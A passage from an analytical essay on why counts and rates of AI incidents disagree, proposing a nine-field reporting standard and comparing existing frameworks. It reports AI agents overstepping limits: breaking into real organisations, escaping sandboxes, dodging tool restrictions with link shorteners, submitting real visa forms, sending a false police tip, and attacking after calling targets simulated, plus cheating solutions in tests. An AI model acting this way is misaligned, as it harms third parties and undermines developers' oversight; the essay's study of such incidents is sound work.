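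Counts also depend on the unit. According to noze's summary, the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a group of about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The same breach can therefore count as one incident, about 700 or more than 70,000, depending on whether the investigator counts breaches, agents or messages. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced the activity of OpenAI's agents to other websites, including Vanderbilt University's, where the agents had requested a single news page tens of thousands of times. Axios's sources probably did not count messages or page requests as incidents, but they could have counted agents, runs or groups of related runs, which would give very different totals.

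Mills suggests that the number follows from the scale of testing. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of bad behaviour can produce tens of thousands of incidents. The article cites the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, which says the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. But Anthropic designed those runs so that the model could not finish the task without escaping, and most test runs are not designed that way.

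A rate from ordinary monitoring is a better check. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual responses). If 0.01% of the 481 million transcripts contained such behaviour, there would be about 48,000 cases. This figure is only illustrative, because completions and transcripts are different units and Mythos Preview did not produce all the transcripts. But it shows that the same company could have had both four severe incidents and tens of thousands of lesser ones.

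Anthropic described some of these lesser cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limit. Some involved US government sites. Anthropic considered their impact minimal and ranked them well below the four incidents.

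This ranking also affects the count of four. On an ordinary reading, a model that runs commands on somebody else's server through a software flaw has gained unauthorised access to it. If any October case fits that description, the September total depends on a judgment of severity as well as the wording about access. The October report gives examples by category rather than a total, so a reader cannot add them to the four.

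### One event in Britain, four counts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. It ran the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's statement in Cyber Daily. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

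The AI Incident Database records all this as one incident, with four news and official reports attached. The count for the same event is therefore 1, 4, 10 or 19, depending only on the unit counted. The OECD's monitor similarly has a single entry for Anthropic's July disclosure, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is dated 1 September and covers break-ins at three organisations.

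Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unintended actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The other models together appear to have taken such actions in one of their 79 runs, or about 1%. Even within one challenge, then, the overall rate of 8% depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model.

AISI's rate of nine runs in 43 is about 4,900 times Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006. Much of that difference must come from the frame, because AISI's figure covers one model on one task with the internet always open. But AISI also used a different definition. AISI (2026) describes the worst case as an attempt to slip malicious code into a software project, and calls it a serious incident although it caused "no real-world harm". Anthropic's July rule counted a run only if the model had gained access. Separating the effects of frame and definition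 would require knowing how many of AISI's nine runs met Anthropic's rule.

### When the model says it is in a simulation

Anthropic's attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident shows most clearly how a definition can change a rate. In a simulated version of the task, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. Excluding runs where a model said this before acting reduces the newer models' rate to zero, with the same transcripts and detector.

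It is debatable whether such runs should count, because the models were right that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic had built. Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) still recommends treating the behaviour as important evidence. In the paper's replications of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

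Their argument is strong because a rule that exempts any model whose output describes its situation as a simulation makes the classification depend on that output. Both the AISI case and Anthropic's incidents show that the output can be wrong when the targets are real. A count based on actions avoids this problem. Publishing the simulated and real cases separately would preserve the information Anthropic worries about losing.

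On 30 July, Anthropic considered the July incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. By 9 September, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and it regretted having relied so much on what Claude said it believed. A count of alignment failures could therefore have risen from zero to three without any new incidents. Anthropic's view changed after investigators reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, and examined their internal activity. A more precise definition of alignment failure would not have settled the classification in July without those tests.

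### METR's list of 44

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses yet another rule. It includes events in which an agent deliberately took steps clearly against its user's intention, and excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. The runs behind Opus 5.5's 1.5% would therefore probably not qualify, whereas Axios's total deliberately includes stress tests. The three July incidents fit METR's rule poorly on Anthropic's first reading of them, since the models had orders to attack and thought the targets were part of the exercise, but fit it better on Anthropic's second reading.

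METR's list had 44 incidents in the version based on its risk report for February and March 2026. METR took 18 from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Its staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests but listed only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Including them all would bring the total to more than 126, so selection alone shrank the list by about two-thirds.

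Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies get onto this list by publishing detailed accounts of their failures, so the counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. An AI agent searched the public documents, and Claude Opus 4.7, which is responsible for seven of the 44 incidents, graded the incidents' severity.

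### Which gaps have a known cause

The next table pairs the figures and gives the likeliest reason for each gap.

| Pair | Size of gap | Main cause | What nobody can assign from published figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 incidents in 141,006, and 4 in 481 million | 2,560-fold | Frame | How much comes from counting transcripts instead of runs |
| 4 incidents, and the 7 runs in them | 1.75-fold | Unit | Nothing |
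| No incidents known on 22 July, and 3 on 24 July | None to three | Detector | How many earlier cases remain unknown |
| AISI's 9 runs in 43, and Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 | 4,900-fold | Frame and definition | The share of each |
| Opus 5.5's 1.5%, and 7 runs in 481 million | About a million-fold | Frame and definition (seeking to escape against getting into a real system) | The share of each, and any difference between the models |
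| 30% and 0% in the recreated Mythos 5 incident | All or nothing | Definition | Nothing |
| METR's 44, and Axios's tens of thousands | At least 450-fold | Definition, frame and selection | Most of it |
| Anthropic's 4, and Axios's tens of thousands | At least 5,000-fold | Definition, frame and perhaps unit | Most of it |

On this evidence, the choice of denominator affects the rates most, and the debate over definitions and detection leaves it out. That favours Mengesha, Abraham and their colleagues, who would start with exposure. But the largest denominator in the table is also the least informative, so companies would have to publish how many runs gave the model a chance to take the action being counted, not just how many transcripts they searched.

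At first, the raw counts depended mostly on detection. Hardly anyone was reading the transcripts, so incidents would have been missed under any definition, and a two-day search found three of the four severe incidents now known. After that, the definition view's prediction holds up better. Searching thousands of times as many transcripts found no further severe incidents, whereas including attempts and milder behaviour probably added thousands to the Axios total. This can't be confirmed, because the total came from unnamed sources and without a list of events.

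The percentages from tests support the view of Chouldechova and colleagues instead. The 1.5%, 21%, 30% and 80% all describe Claude models crossing a boundary in a test and could easily end up in one chart, but they estimate the chance of different actions, by different models, on tasks with different ways out. Only the 30% and 80% come from the same exercise and can be compared. In that exercise, the newer models took the harmful action less often than Mythos 5 did.

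### Correct the figures or collect them again

Arithmetic alone can close some of these gaps. Anthropic and AISI each published counts in more than one unit, so anyone can convert Anthropic's incidents into runs, or AISI's runs into actions. Working out the July rate requires only the size of the missed batch.

Other differences can be resolved only by going back to the records. AI companies that keep their transcripts can apply a new rule to old events, whereas a health department can't re-examine a rash that faded last year. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January, so its records go back at least several months. It could apply a common definition to the October cases, and METR could reclassify the cheating solutions it left off its list. This would mainly take computing time and reviewers' attention.

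Outsiders can't correct the Axios total, because its sources didn't supply the number of test runs to divide it by or the share of serious cases to multiply it by. The companies would have to publish a list that classifies each case, and the total would probably change while they were making it, since the sources expected it to grow. Early disclosures have been incomplete before. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies' later accounts disclosed more than their first ones.

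An outside investigation doesn't necessarily supply the missing figures either. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July, according to the METR text that beSpacific (2026) republished. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation can explain one breach in detail, but a count based on it would cover about a week. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers more time, because it gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents.

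Researchers could use traces on the open web to check the companies' records independently, which they can't do by rereading the transcripts. Without relying on OpenAI's logs, the researchers in Fortune's report found agents' messages on text-sharing sites and close to 30 edits on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki. If OpenAI matched such finds against the incidents it had detected itself, the overlap would give a much more reliable capture-recapture estimate than the overlap between two news trackers. The estimate would still cover only actions that left a public trace, and an agent that broke into a private database might leave none.

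## What a shared reporting standard would have to contain

A reporting standard can make organisations publish the figures readers need to compare their incident counts, though it can't make them find the same incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until AI has standards for reporting and analysing incidents. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols.

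### Nine fields

Comparisons that have already failed show which fields such a standard needs.

| Field | What to publish | A comparison that fails without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case definition | The full rule and its version number | 26.1% and 0.16% of agent skills, from the same two marketplaces |
| Certainty tier | How many cases are suspected, probable and confirmed | Four confirmed Claude incidents, and tens of thousands from unnamed sources |
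| Unit of count | What counts as one, with totals in other units | One, four, ten or 19 for the same event in Britain |
| Exposure | The number of opportunities for the harm | Driverless-car crashes, which nearly doubled while crashes per mile fell |
| Sampling frame | The pool of items that the searchers drew on | Incidents per million in 141,006 test runs and in 481 million transcripts |
| Detector | The tool, its version and settings, and its measured error rates | Attack success rates of 1.9% and 7.7% from the same 520 responses |
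| Search effort | How much of the pool somebody searched, and how closely | No known Claude incidents on 22 July, and three on 24 July |
| Dates | When the event happened, and when somebody detected and reported it | A Claude incident from January that became public in September |
| Severity | The scale, and the number of cases at each level | Break-ins at real organisations, and models using link shorteners to get round a limit |

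Exposure, sampling frame and search effort are easy to confuse. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by Claude, the exposure was the number of test runs in which the model could reach the internet. The sampling frame was the pool of transcripts, and the search effort was a quick scan of every transcript followed by a closer review of about 2% of them.

A shared standard needs two documents: a short record for each event, and a statement to accompany every published count or rate. The event record can hold the definition, tier, unit, dates and severity. The other four fields describe a search rather than a single event, so they belong in the statement. For example, a hospital that reports one wrong dose does not know how many doses chatbots have recommended across the country, so it could not fill in a field for exposure.

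For AI developers, the statement must cover the company's own use of a model as well as its customers' use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before public release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Dividing all of a model's incidents by its public use alone would overstate its incident rate.

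### What incident and evaluation reports can share

Incident and vulnerability reports can use the same definition of an act, such as gaining unauthorised access to a computer, and the same fields for units, dates and who or what detected the act. But they can't share a denominator, because testers set the amount of exposure themselves.

Severity also means different things in incident reports and evaluation reports. An incident report records what happened to somebody, while an evaluation report can only estimate what the model's actions would have done outside the test. A test transcript can confirm that a model tried to send a password to a stranger, but if the stranger and the password were both invented, nobody was harmed. A total that combined both kinds of case would therefore have no clear meaning.

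Evaluation reports also need to include the number of attempts per request, how the testers combined the results, the model's settings, which safeguards were on, and whether the model could finish its task without misbehaving. Incident reports need to record who was affected and when somebody told them.

Some events belong in both an evaluation record and an incident record. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic could file both records under the same identification number so that nobody counts the episode twice. The unit field would show whether it was one incident or 20.

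### An illustration: the share of malicious agent skills

The definition, marketplace and numbers in this example are invented. Under version 1.0 of the definition, a malicious skill is one that makes an agent act against the person who installed it, in a way that its listing does not disclose. Careless code and access that the listing openly requests don't count. Each skill goes in the highest tier whose test it passes.

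| Tier | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected | A scanner has flagged the skill, and nobody has reviewed it yet |
| Probable | Reviewers who have seen the skill, its listing and its software project judge that it meets the definition |
| Confirmed | The harmful behaviour has occurred in a test run or on a user's computer |

The scanner flags 8,000 of the marketplace's 100,000 skills. Reviewers have checked 6,000 of the flags so far, cleared 5,700 skills and upheld 300. Researchers then ran those 300 and saw harmful behaviour from 120 of them. The published statement might look like this:

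| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Case definition | Malicious agent skill, version 1.0 |
| Certainty tier | 120 confirmed, 180 probable, 2,000 suspected |
| Unit of count | One distinct skill, with identical copies counted once |
| Exposure | 100,000 skills for the share; 4 million installations for the risk to users, of which 800 were of confirmed skills |
| Sampling frame | Every skill on one marketplace on 1 June |
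| Detector | Scanner name, version, settings and language model; reviewers upheld 5% of the flags they checked, and 2 of 2,000 unflagged skills |
| Search effort | Scanned all instructions and scripts; reviewed 6,000 flags in random order; ran 300 skills once each |
| Dates | Listing date for each case; scan on 2 June; count closed on 30 June |
| Severity | 90 confirmed skills stole passwords or files, and 30 inserted advertising |

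A headline could correctly report that 8% of these skills were flagged, that 2.3% were cases of some kind, or that 0.12% were confirmed malicious. A reader with the full statement can also estimate how many skills meet the definition. Reviewers have upheld 300 and should find about 100 more among the 2,000 flags they haven't checked. The check of unflagged skills suggests that the scanner missed about 92 more, for a total of roughly 490, or 0.5%. Since the estimate of 92 is based on only two skills found in that check, the total could plausibly be between 0.4% and 0.7%.

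Published figures for real skills fit different tiers. ClawHub's 46.8% is a rate of suspected cases. The 0.52% from Holzbauer and colleagues is closest to a rate of probable cases, though only among skills already flagged. The 0.16% from *Do Not Mention This to the User* is a rate of confirmed cases.

The version number matters even for the confirmed tier. Yang and colleagues' stricter rule about intent excluded about 40% of the skills behind that 0.16%, so a version 2.0 that required intent could cut the confirmed count by a similar share without any change in the marketplace. The confirmed count is also a minimum, because a short test would miss a skill that waits a month before stealing anything.

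### What existing forms ask for

Four schemes cover parts of the list. The OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. The European Commission has published a draft form for high-risk AI systems and a template for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's and the Commission's forms with a proposal from CSET, then wrote their own template. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

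The table covers the fields that describe a single event.

| Field | OECD framework | EU forms | Template by Sidhu and colleagues | US practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case definition | "AI incident", which requires harm | "Serious incident", which requires harm | No field | "Control incident" and near miss, version 1.0 |
| Certainty tier | Asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Known, estimated or unknown, for dates and amounts | No tiers in the definitions |
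| Unit of count | One event or a series of events | One serious incident | One number for all reports about an incident | One occurrence, with one or more agents |
| Dates | A timeline | Start, detection and end | Start, detection, end and submission | A reconstruction of what the agents did |
| Severity | Harm types and a measure of severity | Harm types and a measure of severity | Harm types, people affected and economic damage | Each organisation sets its own score |

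The new template improves on the EU forms in a few places. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's "end date" could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their template defines it as the day the system returned to normal. It also lets a reporter mark a date as estimated, so a guess isn't later mistaken for a fact. But it has no tier for whether the event counts as a case, and no field for when the reporter told the people affected. Hoefer reports that a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The template has fields for the first two dates, but the reporter would have to add the third in a free-text box.

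The US practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone is harmed. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, although it fell below California's threshold. A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose would not qualify, because it hasn't crossed a boundary its operator set. Actions caused by somebody else's prompt injection don't qualify either, because the agencies treat them as instructed.

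"Near miss" also has more than one meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it for an event that could have caused harm but didn't, while the US agencies use it for an event that nearly became a control incident. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and does no damage, the event is a near miss under the first definition and a full incident under the second. Counts of "near misses" that use different definitions could therefore have hardly any events in common.

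The agencies also leave the meaning of "significant" mostly to the companies, asking each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores. They list severity scoring as an area for future work. As a result, two laboratories could both follow the document and report very different numbers from identical logs.

Existing schemes collect much less information about the search. The template has no field for the number of uses. For the other forms, Sidhu and colleagues describe questions about the product's version and the context of its use. Under their separate monitoring guidelines, companies should record false alarms and missed cases. This is close to the information required for the detector field, but those figures don't appear on the form a regulator would receive. One of the ten US practices is to validate monitors, but none is about measuring exposure.

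The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps mainly with evidence. Companies that sign it must manage systemic risks, partly by reporting incidents (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Sidhu and colleagues draw on the Code for their guideline that companies should keep inputs, outputs and model versions. A company with these logs could calculate its exposure later, even if no form requires it today.

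### Escalation criteria tested on ten incidents

Severity fields are useful only if they identify the right events. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real cases.

The criteria work as a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the event is in scope. If the event involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control, the assessor escalates it immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, rates the combined harm from all of them, and checks whether that harm crosses borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

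Five of the ten cases ended in "escalate", two in the milder "alert" and three in "discard". The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. They had more trouble with harms that build up across many incidents. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have triggered a response. The case was escalated only because the researchers grouped the images by their common cause.

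Even that result is uncertain, because the criteria, applied strictly, would seem to escalate three cases instead of five. The flowchart requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5 for this kind of escalation. Gomez and colleagues say that neither the deepfakes nor a second case, psychological harm from chatbots, reached 4 in any category on the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no rule for combining those scores.

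The paper argues that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 miss incidents because they mostly require confirmed harm, assess incidents one at a time, and assume that each has a beginning and an end. This is a convincing reading of the laws, but the experiment tested the researchers' own criteria. The researchers also chose the ten cases, two of which share an entry in the AI Incident Database, and had no independent list of which cases deserved escalation. Cases chosen this way can show where a rule fails, but they can't be used to estimate its sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

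For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator would respond when harmful chatbot conversations rise abnormally, not merely because they occur. The arithmetic seems right to me, since a trigger that is always on can't show when harm increases.

Recognising an abnormal rate requires agreed harm categories, a measure of exposure and several periods of earlier data, but most forms lack fields for these.

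### Joining old counts to new ones

Any definition of an AI incident will change, so a standard needs a procedure for linking counts made under the old definition to counts made under the new one. An incident tracker could have two people independently apply both definitions to each event in a sample.

Suppose a tracker recorded 1,000 incidents last year under version 1 of its counting rule and 900 this year under version 2. To compare the two years, it applies both versions to a random sample of 500 of last year's submissions, including rejected ones. If 200 qualify under version 1 and 150 under version 2, the comparability ratio is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75, so last year's 1,000 incidents are equivalent to about 750 under version 2. Incidents therefore rose by about 20%, although the published total fell by 10%.

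The double-coded sample must include rejected submissions, because records accepted under the old rule contain none of the events that only the new rule admits. If the tracker had double-coded only its accepted incidents, it would have found that 120 of 200 still counted, a ratio of 0.6. Last year's total would then have become 600, and the rise would have appeared to be 50%.

The OECD may face this problem. It switched its monitor from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024, and is re-annotating the incidents and hazards it had collected before then. Re-annotation will remove old entries that the new method would reject, but it won't add events that the old method wrongly discarded unless the OECD also goes back to the original news.

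A new detector needs the same treatment as a new definition. If the monitor replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, its counts could jump even if its written definition stayed the same. Coding the same few hundred events with both models would show how large the jump was. Trackers would probably have to repeat this every year and calculate separate ratios for different kinds of events, such as those involving deepfakes and driverless cars.

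### Who would maintain the definitions

US health departments vote on the disease definitions they have to use, but no comparable body exists for AI. Of the obvious candidates for that role, the OECD has the widest membership and already has a definition and a framework. NIST and its partner agencies have technical expertise and a versioned document, but the document covers only one kind of incident and comes from one government. The AI Incident Database has the most practical experience with hard cases, but Wei and Heim find that independent databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society.

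Companies could also write the standard themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they would then be deciding what counts as a failure of their own systems. The forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* deals with getting timely information to the right people.

The best arrangement is probably a body without enforcement powers, where trackers and regulators vote and companies can comment. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad, and that reporters trust non-regulators more.

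The maintainers of a shared standard would need to keep its reporting forms up to date, as well as its definitions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA revised its form in November to remove duplicate questions and help analysts spot linked attacks. If analysts then recognise ten reports as one campaign, the number of incidents could fall even though the attacks haven't changed. The maintainers would therefore need to record the date of such a revision alongside the counts.

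### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes control. US policy is inconsistent on whether they must report. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but days later three agencies published voluntary practices.

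Supporters of voluntary reporting usually cite aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes reporters' names, and the aviation regulator can't normally use the reports to punish anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues for a voluntary national hub for AI on the grounds that it would inform policy while preserving useful innovation.

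The railways copied the aviation system and also put NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 US rail companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI may turn out more like rail, because developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

Recent voluntary reports from AI companies are useful but hard to compare. In September, OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It also promised to publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). If every company writes its own framework, one company may report six incidents and another two only because the first has a broader rule for what to report.

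Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, gives a more encouraging example. The evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they attempted a database attack and impersonated staff. Both organisations published accounts of the incident, though no law required them to. Neely thinks each was open partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure works only when the victim notices the incident, and the organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

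Evidence from other industries favours requiring reports of serious harm. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply an estimated 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database. Wei and Heim also cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But the rule has to be clear. In states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

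Near misses are better suited to voluntary reports, because they are numerous and companies can easily avoid recognising them. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. GovAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report near misses, which is reasonable for those that leave clear traces in logs. Mandatory and voluntary reports belong in separate columns, because a rise in mandatory reports is some evidence of more incidents, while a rise in voluntary ones may only mean that companies have become more candid.

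### Penalties and confidentiality

Hoefer points out that a report explaining exactly what went wrong can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor by showing what a company's engineers knew and when. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach may make other companies less willing to volunteer such details.

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal and suggests that developers pay a deposit that is refunded in stages if they take part in good faith. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent.

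A safe harbour for companies that report incidents could hurt victims, whom Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, already considers dangerously exposed under the US practices. A narrow safe harbour could avoid much of this harm by stopping regulators from fining a company because of its own report, while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. Wei and Heim find that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, and suggest running separate ones. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, similarly argues that harmonising cyber reports requires tying them to public purposes.

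Safe harbours also affect reporting rates. If one begins in January and reports double by March, the most likely reason is that companies are less afraid to report. Analysts would have to treat the start date as a break in the series, as they would a change in definition.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a full account of a security flaw can help attackers. An existing agreement lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. A regulator could publish the definition, number of cases, error rates and search effort without identifying individual flaws. Usage figures, which measure exposure, are more sensitive because they reveal how much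 business a company does, so an independent body could hold them and publish only the rates.

### Small developers and open models

A nine-field standard could burden a company with ten employees. The standard could scale duties by size, as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, the bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents. It would require independent annual audits only for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

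The two documents could follow the same division, with every company filing the short event record and only those with large numbers of users publishing a full statement of exposure, detectors and search effort. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep the first report brief and let companies add technical details later. Without full statements from small developers, though, nobody could calculate their rates, so their incident counts would be weak evidence of how safe their products are.

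Incidents involving open models are harder to track because a developer can't see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread between devices. They recommend collecting reports across the whole supply chain, including from businesses that build products on a model. Evidence on ordinary consumer goods supports this approach. In a European survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

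Wider reporting still wouldn't measure exposure, meaning how much people use each model. A download count doesn't show whether someone used a model once or a million times. Even if both cause the same harm per use, an open model will probably have fewer recorded incidents than a closed one whose developer reads the logs, so a simple ranking would make the open model look safer.

### Definitions that freeze too early

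Standardising now could lock in categories that soon make no sense. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on technology from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, which would put most current incidents under "other". But they also warn that continual revision prevents comparisons over time.

Version numbers and double-coding make this choice less stark because they let a definition change on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, with a published ratio for converting between versions. They work only if the event records contain enough facts to apply the new rule to old cases. For example, the US practices exclude actions that result from prompt injection. If a later version included them, a tracker that had kept such events and recorded their cause could quickly recalculate its old totals.
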